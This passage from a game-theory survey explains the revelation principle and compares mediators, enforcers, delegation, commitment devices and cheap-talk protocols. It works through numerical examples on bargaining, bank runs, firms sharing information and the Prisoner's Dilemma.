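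The need to induce truthful reports can eliminate the entire gain from sharing information. In another of Dai and Merotto's examples, each firm privately knows its product's quality, which raises both demand and cost. Let $w$ be the weight of quality in demand and $1-w$ its weight in cost. With two firms and $r=\tfrac14$, sharing information would not raise their total profit if $w$ is at most 1/11. If $w$ is between 1/11 and 1/3, the firms would gain by agreeing, before they learn their information, to share it. Once they have learned it, however, no mediator without access to that information can get them to reveal it. If $w$ is at least 1/3, a mediator can sometimes obtain part of the gain.

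Firms could also announce their demand publicly and simultaneously, without a mediator. Under the same pricing condition, such announcements are always uninformative when demand is private. Each firm would choose whichever message led its competitors to charge the most, and it would hear the same announcements from them whatever it said. A mediator can make what a firm hears depend on what it reports. This advantage shrinks if some firms lose access to the mediator, because the remaining firms have less information to exchange but are just as tempted to lie.

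## How the revelation principle relates the two kinds of mechanism

Dai and Merotto found that no mediator can get competing firms to reveal their costs. Firms could also exchange information without a mediator who recommends prices, for example by holding several rounds of talks, passing sealed figures through a trade association, or paying a consultant to publish averages. Dai and Merotto did not examine every such arrangement, but the revelation principle extends their finding to all of them, because any equilibrium of any arrangement has an equivalent in which the players report honestly to a mediator and then follow its recommendations.

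### Honest reports under enforced outcomes

In a mechanism that fixes the outcome, a message can be something other than a type, such as a bid, a vote or a list of demands. Let $z_i$ be player $i$'s message and $y(z)$ the outcome that the rule assigns to everyone's messages. Suppose that the plans $z_i^*(t_i)$ form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. By the revelation principle, some direct mechanism then produces the same outcome for every collection of types and makes honest reporting a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

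The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes constructs that mechanism. Players report their types, and the mechanism assigns the outcome that their equilibrium messages would have produced, $x(t)=y(z^*(t))$. In the original equilibrium, type $t_i$ does at least as well with its own message as with any other, including the message that another type $\hat t_i$ would have sent:

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(y(z_i^*(t_i),z_{-i}^*(t_{-i})),t\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(y(z_i^*(\hat t_i),z_{-i}^*(t_{-i})),t\big).$$

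Replacing $y(z^*(\cdot))$ with $x(\cdot)$ on both sides gives the BIC inequality, where the left side is the payoff from honesty and the right side is the payoff from claiming to be $\hat t_i$.

Suppose two bidders have independent values for a painting, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. In the direct version, the bidders report their values and the auctioneer charges the winner half of what they reported. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $v'$ wins with probability $v'$ and has an expected payoff of $v'(v-v'/2)$, which is largest when $v'=v$. The bidders no longer gain by understating their values, because the auctioneer already charges only half the reported value.

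### Honesty and obedience when players act

If players control some of the actions, an arrangement may let them exchange any messages and then act as they like. Under the general revelation principle, any equilibrium of any such arrangement has a corresponding direct coordination mechanism in which honesty and obedience form an equilibrium and lead to the same decisions for every collection of types. The version for enforced outcomes is the special case in which players have no choices to make after they report, so obedience is automatic and only honesty needs to be checked.

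In Myerson's proof, the mediator carries out the players' old strategies on their behalf. The mediator:

1. takes a confidential report of each player's type
2. works out what message each player would have sent in the old equilibrium
3. runs the old mechanism on those messages, which gives an enforceable decision and a reply to each player
4. works out what action each player would have taken after receiving that reply
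5. carries out the enforceable decision and privately recommends those actions.

Where the old strategies or the old mechanism involved chance, the mediator makes the random draws.

If every player is honest and obedient, the new mechanism gives the same result as the old equilibrium. Suppose instead that a player of type $t_i$ reports $r_i$ and then applies some rule $\delta_i$ to the recommendation. Under the old mechanism, this player could have sent the message that type $r_i$ would have sent, worked out what type $r_i$ would have done after the reply, and applied $\delta_i$ to that action. The other players would have behaved the same way, so the expected payoff would have been the same. Because the old strategies were an equilibrium, the deviation is not profitable under either mechanism. This argument covers lying, disobeying, and doing both.

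The new mechanism also leaves players with fewer ways to deviate. They can only imitate another type, whereas the old mechanism also let them send messages that no type sends in equilibrium. They hear only the action to which the old mechanism's reply would have led, so they can no longer use the rest of that reply when choosing an action.

The training contract from the earlier example shows how the mediator can build a double deviation, lying and then disobeying, into the plan itself. In equilibrium, both types claim to be meticulous and collect 5, and the hurried partner then trains the staff quickly. Under the equivalent honest plan, the partner receives 5 whatever they report, and the mediator recommends thorough training to a meticulous partner and quick training to a hurried one. Each type still ends up with 4, without having to lie or disobey.

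### Dishonest equilibria in bargaining

In Myerson's trading example, honesty is not an equilibrium when the mediator splits the difference between the reported values. But there are equilibria in which the traders lie, and Myerson describes three of them.

In one equilibrium, the seller always claims to be strong, that is, to value the object at \$80, and the buyer is honest. A weak buyer, who values the object at \$100, can then buy it for \$90 by being honest or get nothing by claiming to be strong. Under the equivalent honest plan, the traders exchange the object for \$90 whenever the buyer reports \$100, whatever the seller reports. In another equilibrium, the seller is honest and the buyer always claims to value the object at \$20, so they trade at \$10 whenever the seller reports \$0.

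In the remaining equilibrium, each weak trader claims to be strong with probability 0.6. An honest weak seller then faces a report of \$20 from the buyer 80 per cent of the time, because half of all buyers are strong and 60 per cent of the others claim to be. The seller expects $0.8\times10+0.2\times50$, or \$18. Claiming to be strong brings \$90 20 per cent of the time, which is also worth \$18 on average, so the seller is willing to choose at random. Two weak traders fail to trade only when both lie, so they trade with probability 0.64. A weak trader facing a strong one trades only if honest, which happens with probability 0.4.

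The equivalent honest plan uses these probabilities directly, so the mediator, rather than the traders, randomises. A weak seller expects $\tfrac12(0.4\times10)+\tfrac12(0.64\times50)=18$ from reporting honestly and $\tfrac12(0.4\times90)=18$ from lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

| Who lies under the original plan | \$0 seller, \$20 buyer | \$0 seller, \$100 buyer | \$80 seller, \$100 buyer | Chance that a worthwhile trade fails | Traders' total expected gain |
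|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak seller, always | No trade | Trade at \$90 | Trade at \$90 | 25% | \$30 |
| The weak buyer, always | Trade at \$10 | Trade at \$10 | No trade | 25% | \$30 |
| Both weak types, 60% of the time | 0.4 chance, at \$10 | 0.64 chance, at \$50 on average | 0.4 chance, at \$90 | 39% | \$20 |

The best honest plan did better than all three, with a failure rate of 1/12 and a total gain of \$33.33. No other institution can have a lower failure rate. If some form of haggling, auction or arbitration had an equilibrium with a lower one, a mediator could copy that equilibrium as an honest plan, which would have a lower failure rate than the best honest plan, a contradiction. Each type would expect the same payoff from the copy as from the original, so anyone willing to take part in one would also be willing to take part in the other. The same reasoning explains why Myerson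 and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem covers every bargaining procedure.

This covers procedures not yet invented, as long as they add no new information or powers. An appraiser who could discover the seller's value, or a government that subsidised the trade, would change the problem. Conversation adds neither information nor powers, and according to *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023), any equilibrium that players reach by talking among themselves has an equivalent in which they report honestly to a mediator and obey it.

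### Four powers over the same game

Because honest plans can stand in for every arrangement, different powers can be compared by the constraints they place on honest plans. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) describe a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor can run, which pays 0, or stay. In one of their cases, staying pays 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, and the depositor has a private signal of the bank's condition that is correct 70 per cent of the time. A regulator knows the bank's true condition and wants to make a run as unlikely as possible.

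Without advice, the depositor stays after a good signal, when staying is worth $0.7\times0.9-0.3=0.33$, and runs after a bad one, when staying is worth $0.3\times0.9-0.7=-0.43$.

If the regulator knows the signal, it can always tell a depositor with a good signal to stay. It can also tell a depositor with a bad signal to stay whenever the bank is solvent, and with some probability $b$ when it is insolvent. That depositor obeys as long as $0.3\times0.9\ge0.7b$, so $b$ can be as high as 0.386.

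A regulator that has to ask for the signal cannot use this plan. A depositor with a good signal would claim to have a bad one, because the advice given after a report of a bad signal reveals more about the bank. Lying would raise the depositor's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.51. The regulator's best plan is to give everyone the advice designed for a bad signal, so it gains nothing by asking.

| Regulator's power | Lowest chance of a run |
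|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Can advise, but has to ask for the signal | 30.7% |
| Can advise, and knows the signal | 21.5% |
| Can freeze withdrawals | 0% |

An outcome that a mediator can achieve when it knows everyone's types is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. Formally, this is a joint distribution of types, actions and any other relevant facts, in which the types and facts are distributed as in the prior. Each player, knowing their own type and recommended action, must want to obey. The mediator does not ask for reports, so there is no honesty constraint. The players' own information still limits what the mediator can achieve. If the depositor's signal were correct 82.5 per cent of the time, even a regulator who knew the signal could not reduce the chance of a run below 33 per cent. Bergemann and Morris report a general result: giving players more information, in a precise sense, shrinks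 the set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every game.

For any given game, the outcomes that are possible under these powers form a chain:

$$\text{Bayes-Nash}\;\subseteq\;\text{communication equilibrium}\;\subseteq\;\text{Bayes correlated equilibrium}\;\subseteq\;\text{all plans}.$$

A mediator who has to ask players for their types can always recommend the actions they would have chosen without it. A mediator who already knows the types can do everything that this mediator can, because it needs players only to obey, not to report honestly. An enforcer who knows the types can impose any plan, provided it controls every action and nobody can refuse to take part. If players have no private types, knowing the types is no better than asking for them. If every player has a strictly dominant action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the enforcer can change anything.

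An enforcer that has to ask for types has no fixed place in this ranking. It can do everything that a mediator who asks can do, since it needs players to report their types honestly but doesn't need them to obey. Compared with a mediator who knows the types, it can do better or worse. It does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it can impose cooperation. On the bridge, a mediator who could see which drivers were urgent would reach the first best of 8.5, while an enforcer that had to ask and could not charge tolls would get no more than 7.

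To see why, let $P_u$ and $P_r$ be the chances that a driver crosses first after reporting "urgent" or "relaxed". The authority could try to deter false claims of urgency by sometimes making drivers wait or jam the bridge. Let $c_u$ and $c_r$ be the expected losses from this after each report. A relaxed driver is honest only if $c_u-c_r\ge4(P_u-P_r)$. In a plan that treats both drivers alike, their total payoff is therefore

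$$10P_u+4P_r-c_u-c_r\;\le\;6P_u+8P_r\;=\;7(P_u+P_r)-(P_u-P_r)\;\le\;7 .$$

The last step holds because only one driver can go first, so $P_u+P_r\le1$, and because both types will be honest only if $P_u\ge P_r$. Treating the drivers differently does not help, since tossing a coin to decide who gets which role would give the same total. Tolls avoid the problem because the authority keeps what the drivers pay, whereas nobody benefits from a jam.

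A mediator who has to ask players for their private information can also be affected by facts that do not matter to one who already knows it. In the earlier example from Dai and Merotto's model, two firms have private demand, common demand is 2 and the unit cost is 4. A second market differs only in having common demand of 3 and a unit cost of 2. A firm's best response to its competitor's price is the same in both markets, so a mediator who knew the firms' demand could achieve the same pricing patterns in both. A mediator who has to ask can pass on some information in the first market but none in the second, where margins are wider.

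### Feasible plans and real institutions

The principle does not imply that real institutions should ask people for their types. Economists use direct mechanisms because they are easy to analyse, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explains. A researcher can find the best direct mechanism and then translate it into a more realistic one, such as an auction or a posted price. Indirect mechanisms may also be simpler and more resistant to collusion, according to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

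Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, lists three good reasons not to want full reports: they may require too much communication, people may find it hard to work out all their preferences, and the designer or other participants may exploit what they learn.

The mediator in the proof of the revelation principle has the same powers as the arrangement it copies, so advice cannot generally replace enforcement. If a court sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by fining defectors, the equivalent honest mechanism has a mediator who can also impose the fine.

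Honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, points out that the principle gives only a necessary condition, though people often mistake it for a sufficient one. No institution can carry out a plan in equilibrium if the plan violates the incentive inequalities, but even when a plan satisfies them, the players may settle on a different equilibrium with a worse outcome.

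Defenders of the principle value it because it identifies what is feasible. Nobody could search through every possible set of rules and find all the equilibria of each. In the trading example, the principle reduces that search to eight numbers and a short list of inequalities. The Academy credits this method with solving problems of institutional design that would otherwise have been intractable in practice.

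Critics object that the revelation principle makes centralisation appear to have no drawbacks. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains that, under the principle, a firm could match the result of any division of authority by having every employee report to the owner, who would make all the decisions and send out instructions. No hierarchy could then do better than the best centralised plan, so the theory cannot explain why owners delegate decisions to managers. This omission is awkward for a field that grew out of Hayek's argument about communication.

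This objection barely weakens the impossibility theorems, because a plan that fails when communication is free will seldom succeed when communication is expensive. The objection is much more serious when someone uses the principle to choose between a centralised and a decentralised organisation. The principle assumes there are no costs of collecting and processing information, and those costs may be the main difference between the two. Mookherjee explains the benefits of delegation with models in which the owner cannot fully commit or in which communication and complex contracts are costly.

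### What each step assumes

Most disputes about the principle concern whether its assumptions hold in a given case. Each step of the proof relies on different ones.

| Step in the proof | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Players report their types to the mediator. | They can describe everything relevant that they know at no cost, and the mediator keeps it confidential. |
| The mediator works out their old messages and actions. | It knows their equilibrium strategies, which usually requires knowing their payoffs and the prior. |
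| The mediator runs the old mechanism. | It has the same powers as the old mechanism, keeps to the rule after hearing the reports, and faces no rival designer. |
| The mediator recommends an action to each player. | All reports come before all actions, so one round of advice is enough. |
| No player gains by deviating. | Players act alone, maximise expected payoffs, find calculation costless, and care about the outcome rather than about lying or obeying as such. |
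| The outcome is the same as before. | Players choose the honest and obedient equilibrium. |

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, commitment is key to the revelation principle, which fails when the designer can renegotiate. A single designer can safely remove messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. But the notes explain that the principle can also fail when two designers compete, because those unused messages can support equilibria that disappear when each designer asks only for types.

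The assumption that calculation takes no effort matters because an honest report can take more work than the message it replaces. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives an example in which the principle fails once players take the effort of computation into account. Hammond relaxes the assumption that players share a prior and know one another's strategies, and recovers a version of the principle. In his version, a player's type must include their beliefs about the other players and about what those players believe, so an honest report must contain far more than a value or a cost.

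## Replacing enforcement with consent, and the mediator with conversation

The revelation principle does not establish how much power is needed to achieve a good outcome. Players may be able to do without an enforcer if they can bind themselves, and without a mediator if they can talk in private.

### Delegated play

In 2006 Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that plays on behalf of any player who authorises it. The mediator announces beforehand how it will play for each possible group of these players. Players are free to decline and choose their own actions.

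Such a mediator can get players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where advice alone fails. As before, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Player 1 then gets the following payoffs.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates unaided | Player 2 defects unaided |
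|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate unaided | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect unaided | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If one player delegates, the other's best response is to delegate too, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate, and the mediator then cooperates for both. Delegating never does worse than the alternatives, but against a player who defects without the mediator, it does only as well as defecting, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

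This mediator has more power than an adviser, because clients cannot defect once they have delegated. But it has less power than an enforcer, because it acts only for players who agreed and can punish only through actions its clients could have taken themselves. An enforcer could impose the outcome that gives one player 3 and the other 0. With this mediator, the second player would decline to delegate and get at least 1.

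Monderer and Tennenholtz focused on *strong mediated equilibrium*, in which everyone delegates and no group of players can leave together and all do better. The plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, because no outcome gives both players more than 2. Other plans deter individuals but not groups. Suppose three people each name a partner, and two who name each other get 3 each while everyone else gets nothing. A mediator could pick a pair at random, which gives each person 2 on average. If one person left, the mediator would pair the other two, and the one who left would get nothing. But two people could leave together, name each other and get 3 each, and the mediator, now playing only for the third, could not stop them.

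If players might leave individually but not in groups, delegation can achieve the first best, the largest total payoff, in every finite symmetric game without private types. The mediator chooses actions that produce this total and assigns the roles at random, so each player expects an equal share. If one player stays out, the mediator plays the others' part of a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which always exists in these games. The outsider then gets at most the equilibrium payoff, which cannot exceed an equal share of the largest total.

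Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, distinguish two kinds of intermediary by what happens when a player opts out. A weak one has the other players carry on as planned. A strong one turns them all against the outsider, even if this hurts them too. In games without private types, the possible outcomes form a chain:

$$\text{Nash}\subseteq\text{correlated equilibrium}\subseteq\text{weak delegation}\subseteq\text{strong delegation}.$$

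A weak intermediary can do some things that an adviser can't. In rock-paper-scissors, it could pick an object at random and make both players choose it. A player gets 0 on average whether they sign up or stay out. But if an adviser recommended the same plan, a player told to choose rock would switch to paper.

A strong intermediary can achieve any lottery over action profiles that gives each player at least what they could guarantee against hostile opponents. In the earlier game with payoffs of (4, 4) at bottom-left, private advice could raise the players' total payoff to at most 6.67, and weak delegation does no better. With strong delegation, the mediator always plays bottom-left, for a total of 8. If player 1 stays out, the mediator plays "right" for player 2, which leaves player 1 with at most 1. If player 2 stays out, it plays "top" for player 1, which leaves player 2 with at most 1.

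The same power could help two firms form a cartel. If "cooperate" means charging a high price, they could escape their Prisoner's Dilemma by letting a platform set their prices. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg work out when even a strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome. After a suitable rescaling of payoffs, that outcome must have a strictly larger total than any other, and each player must be able to guarantee their payoff from it by playing their part. The firms' game does not meet these conditions because high prices give them a larger total than low prices.

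### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, do without the mediator. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, such as a lawyer, a contract or an advertisement, which selects an action in response to the other player's device. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. In one equilibrium, both hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

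A device has to respond to the other device rather than to the action that other device produces. If two shops each promised to charge \$50 less than the other, no pair of prices could satisfy both promises.

By the theorem, any finite two-player game without private types has a set of devices whose equilibria give every payoff pair that some lottery over pairs of actions can produce and that gives each player at least their *min-max* payoff. A player's min-max payoff is the lowest level to which the other player can hold them. The devices are voluntary. A player can ignore them and choose any action in the original game, and the other player's device cannot detect that action in advance.

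The proof works by matching contracts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty it has to overcome with this game.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is strictly dominant, so advice can only produce the payoffs (2, 2). The players would prefer to toss a coin and let the winner fight alone, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. To do this, each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a fallback action, and a contract describing the lottery. If the contracts match, the devices add the two numbers and keep the fractional part of the sum. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Because this is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. As long as one player picks a number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other player cannot bias it.

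If the contracts differ, both players fall back to fighting, so a player who departs from the agreed contract gets at most 2. Tennenholtz had earlier studied computer programs that read each other and then choose actions, but in his equilibria the players' random choices were independent. In this game, the best equal payoff with independent choices is 3.125.

The same method works with more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their actions. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, where fear of future retaliation sustains cooperation, but here the players play the game only once.

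### Private types and punishment

The choice of a device can convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both go to the right place to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. Without communication, they succeed at most two thirds of the time. With devices, they always succeed if a player who has the treasure at home chooses "stay here whatever happens" and a player who doesn't have it chooses "go to the other's home if they are staying, otherwise go to the third place".

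Françoise Forges extended the theorem to games with private types in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Players choose their devices at the interim stage. The equilibria then give exactly the payoffs that satisfy three conditions:

- Some plan from types to lotteries over actions produces them.
- Honest reporting is optimal under that plan.
- Each type gets at least what it could get by refusing to commit and facing punishment.

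A BIC mechanism that controls the same actions must also meet the first two conditions. Consent can therefore achieve exactly the outcomes that such a mechanism can achieve under the participation constraint in the third condition. An enforcer who can compel participation may achieve more outcomes. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, credit Michael Peters with a similar 2013 extension that uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter concept that rules out some empty threats.

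The third condition can be hard to meet because the other players must choose a punishment without knowing the type of the player who refused. Suppose refusing is worth 0 to type A under the first punishment and 4 under the second, while for type B it is worth 4 under the first and 0 under the second. If the other players knew the type, they could hold either type to 0. If they do not know it, every mixture of the two punishments leaves at least one type with 2 or more, so they cannot enforce a plan that gives each type 1.

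The problem does not arise when the same punishment is worst for every type. On the bridge, a driver who refuses to commit can face an opponent who always goes. The refuser's best response is to wait, which is worth 0 whether they are urgent or relaxed. Each driver can therefore commit to a joint plan without an authority at the gates.

The drivers still need an incentive to report honestly, so without payments their total cannot exceed 7, the same limit faced by an authority that has to ask them and cannot charge tolls. But suppose they can commit to paying each other. When their reports differ, the driver who reported "urgent" goes first and pays the other 3. When the reports match, a coin toss decides who goes first. An urgent driver expects 6 from honesty and 4 from lying, while a relaxed driver expects 2.5 from honesty and 1.5 from lying. Both types prefer this arrangement to refusing,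 which would give them 0, and their total reaches the first best of 8.5.

Public good games also have a punishment that works against every type of player, since everyone else can stop contributing. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares repetition with commitment in such games when types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type. Every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game is also available through binding cooperation in a single game. But some payoffs available through binding cooperation cannot be reached through repetition, and the repeated game may have no equilibrium at all.

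*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* considers computer agents that can read one another's code and can agree to reveal their private information only if the other agent's device meets certain conditions. Such agents no longer need rewards for honesty, and the paper gives conditions under which they reach ex post efficiency. In the bridge example, such a device would show proof of an emergency only to a driver who had committed to give way.

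### Talking instead of consulting a mediator

Conversation doesn't bind the players as devices and contracts do, so it can at best replace a mediator who only recommends actions. Even that is difficult, because the mediator tells each player only their own action. Players who talk among themselves must choose a joint plan at random so that each learns their own part but none learns the whole plan.

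Two players cannot do this with words alone, because each hears everything the other says. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) states that two players without private types can only arrange lotteries over Nash equilibria. In the game with (4, 4) at bottom-left, their payoffs then total at most 6.

The players could do better with sealed envelopes. For each of the three non-zero cells, they would write the row on one card and the column on another, seal the cards in matching envelopes, and clip the pair together. Each would shuffle the pairs out of the other's sight. They would then draw one pair, and player 1 would open the row envelope and player 2 the column envelope. Encryption can replace the envelopes. Gerardi credits Amparo Urbano and José Vila with the result that two players can reproduce every correlated and communication equilibrium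 if they can solve only problems of limited computational complexity. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple digital envelope in which a player announces a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Others can't tell which until the player reveals the factors.

With a third player, some messages can be private, and simple codes are enough. Gerardi gives an example in which three players choose among three plans with equal probability. Player 3 is to wait under plans 1 and 2 and go under plan 3, and must learn only which action to take.

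Player 1 secretly makes a table like the one below by shuffling the plans and the codes. Player 2 receives only the first and third columns, picks a row at random, and sends the code in that row to player 3, who has received the last two columns from player 1.

| Player 2's pick | Plan selected | Code | Player 3's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 2 | Plan 3 | 3 | Go |
| 3 | Plan 1 | 2 | Wait |

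If player 2 picks 1, player 3 receives the code 1 and learns that their action is to wait, but not whether the plan is 1 or 2. Player 1 knows the whole table but not the row, and player 2 knows the row but not the plan. A full protocol repeats the procedure so that every player learns their own action.

### How many players it takes

The weakness of this protocol is that player 2 can send the wrong code. Researchers have found several ways to prevent this, and the number of players required depends on the method.

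In Imre Bárány's 1992 scheme, two players send every message to a third. If the messages conflict, the receiver stops the conversation, everyone checks the records, and the others hold the culprit to the min-max payoff. Forges had used a similar scheme in 1990 to build *universal mechanisms*, which let players with private types reproduce any communication equilibrium. Both results require at least four players. They also rely on threats that the players might not carry out, because the punishment can hurt those who inflict it, and a receiver who notices a conflict might prefer to keep quiet.

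Later work therefore uses *sequential equilibrium*, which requires players to act in their own interest even after events that would not occur if everyone followed the plan. In Ben-Porath's *Cheap Talk in Games with Incomplete Information* (2003), players punish cheating by switching to an ordinary Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game, so carrying out the punishment is in their own interest. Three players are then enough, but every type must expect a higher payoff from the plan than from the punishment. Ben-Porath had obtained an approximate version for games without private types in *Correlation Without Mediation* (1998).

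Gerardi's method needs no punishment because three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar cannot change what the fourth player believes. The method needs at least five players, since with only four, everyone would take part in every exchange and no message would be private.

Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, reduced the number of players needed to four by running eleven versions of the protocol at once. These are a main version, six in which a different pair of players never speak directly, and four in which a different player sends no messages. The players use the main version if nobody has tampered with it, and otherwise the first of the six that nobody has tampered with. If someone has tampered with all seven, the players compare their messages, identify the culprit, and use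 the version in which that player was silent. Every version selects plans with the same probabilities, so a player gains nothing by tampering.

| Result | Players | Equilibrium | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bárány | At least 4 | Nash | No private types; players can check past messages |
| Forges | At least 4 | Bayes-Nash | Private types allowed |
| Ben-Porath | At least 3 | Sequential | Every type does worse in some Bayes-Nash equilibrium |
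| Gerardi | At least 5 | Sequential | Private types allowed |
| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Perfect Bayesian | No private types in the main theorem; the method extends to them |

When players have private types, Gerardi's and Ben-Porath's results also assume that every combination of types can occur. Otherwise a mediator might deter a lie by recommending an action after two reports that cannot both be true, and the player who heard the recommendation might know that it was a bad idea and ignore it. Heller, Solan and Tomala show in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that when all players always have the same information, three players can obtain every communication equilibrium payoff by talking.

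Most of these protocols select from a finite list of equally likely items, so they can produce only rational probabilities. To produce an irrational probability such as $1/\sqrt2$, Gerardi has two players announce random numbers and add them, as in the matching contracts. The sum selects one of several equilibria whose probabilities are all rational. This method covers every correlated equilibrium if all the payoffs are rational.

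Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, proposes a finite protocol for five or more players that would also cover irrational payoffs and would not reveal which of those equilibria the players are using. The proof has a gap, because player 5 alone passes on all three coded copies of player 4's instruction and could replace them with three copies of another valid instruction. Player 4 would not notice, so the protocol does not deter cheating by a single player, which it needs to do.

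### Where an enforcer is still needed

All of these conversations protect only against a player who cheats alone. In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 could work out the whole plan by pooling what they know, whereas a mediator would have told each of them only their own part. Conversation also cannot supply facts that no player knows, such as the condition of the bank whose regulator advises depositors. Like advice, it cannot get players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

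Consent can replace the power to dictate actions, but someone must still enforce the contract. If either spouse could dismiss the flexible lawyer at the last moment and turn aggressive, both would have a reason to do so. A court needs some power to hold them to their choice of lawyer, though less than it would need to dictate how they behave. The delegate must also be able to carry out the action. Only the partner who knows how the firm works can train the staff, so a contract to delegate can't prevent careless training.

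What people can secure by refusing a plan also limits what they will agree to. Suppose a factory earns 6 if it pollutes a river and 3 if it filters its waste, while a laundry downstream earns 1 if the factory pollutes and 8 if it filters. The laundry has no way to hurt the factory. Without payments, the factory will accept only plans under which it always pollutes, so the total is 7 instead of 11. The table compares the largest total payoff that each power can achieve in this case and in the earlier games.

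| Game | No help | Advice | Strong delegation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) at bottom-left | 6 | 6.67 | 8 | 8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fight or relinquish | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Factory and laundry | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

*On the Value of Correlation* proposes two ratios for such comparisons. The *mediation value* is the best total under advice divided by the best total without it, and the *enforcement value* is the largest possible total divided by the best total under advice. Fight or relinquish has the highest enforcement value in the table, 2.5, yet its players can reach the maximum by consent. The factory and the laundry cannot, although their enforcement value is only 1.57. A high enforcement value therefore means that advice alone falls far short of the largest possible total, but the players may still be able to reach that total without coercion.

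Whether consent can replace enforcement depends on what each person gets by refusing, whether the others can lower that payoff whatever the person's type, and whether those who gain can compensate those who lose. If the laundry can commit to paying the factory 5 for filtering, the factory gets 8 and the laundry 3, and both will sign. If each side's costs are private, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem may rule out an efficient voluntary deal. Expected-externality payments could still produce the efficient decision, but only if an authority could prevent either side from opting out. A regulator could start by offering the two firms a binding contract. If they refuse it even though the payment exceeds the measured cost of filtering, the regulator should check that measurement, and whether the firms trust the contract, before concluding that it needs the power to compel them.

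## Many equilibria and an unknown prior

Even if honesty and obedience form an equilibrium of a direct mechanism, the players may settle on a worse equilibrium. The proof of the revelation principle also usually requires the designer to know the prior, which may not be the case.

### When everyone lies

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example of a direct mechanism with both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium. Two agents each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Each reports a type, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Suppose the designer gets 10 if both are honest, 4 if both lie and 1 if only one lies.

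An agent loses 1 by lying if he expects the other to be honest, and loses 1 by being honest if he expects the other to lie, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to be honest and also for both to lie. There are also equilibria in which each agent lies half the time. They give the designer $\tfrac14\cdot10+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot1=4$, the same as when both always lie.

Whitmeyer then adds a third message, C, which works like a challenge to the other agent's honesty. An agent's payoffs become:

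| The agent's message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is better than lying whatever the other agent does, so nobody lies. If nobody lies, telling the truth is better than sending C. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 10 for certain. Nobody sends C in this equilibrium, so the usual proof of the revelation principle would discard it as an unused message.

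No direct mechanism can do as well. To get 10, the designer must learn both agents' types exactly, so each agent must send a different report for each of their two possible types. A direct mechanism has only two reports for each agent, which leaves none for a challenge. Any direct mechanism with an equilibrium that gives the designer 10 is therefore the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and it has the same bad equilibria.

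### A principle of optimism

Whether the bad equilibria matter depends on how the designer judges a mechanism that has several. Let $S$ be the set of payoffs that the designer could get in the different equilibria, and let $V(S)$ be the single number by which the designer judges the mechanism. An optimist uses the best payoff in $S$, a pessimist uses the worst, and others might average the two. Whitmeyer assumes that $V(S)$ is never above the best payoff or below the worst, and that a small change in $S$ changes it only slightly. He also assumes that:

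- there are finitely many types, outcomes and messages
- the designer and the agents share a prior that gives every combination of types a positive probability
- the designer commits to the mechanism.

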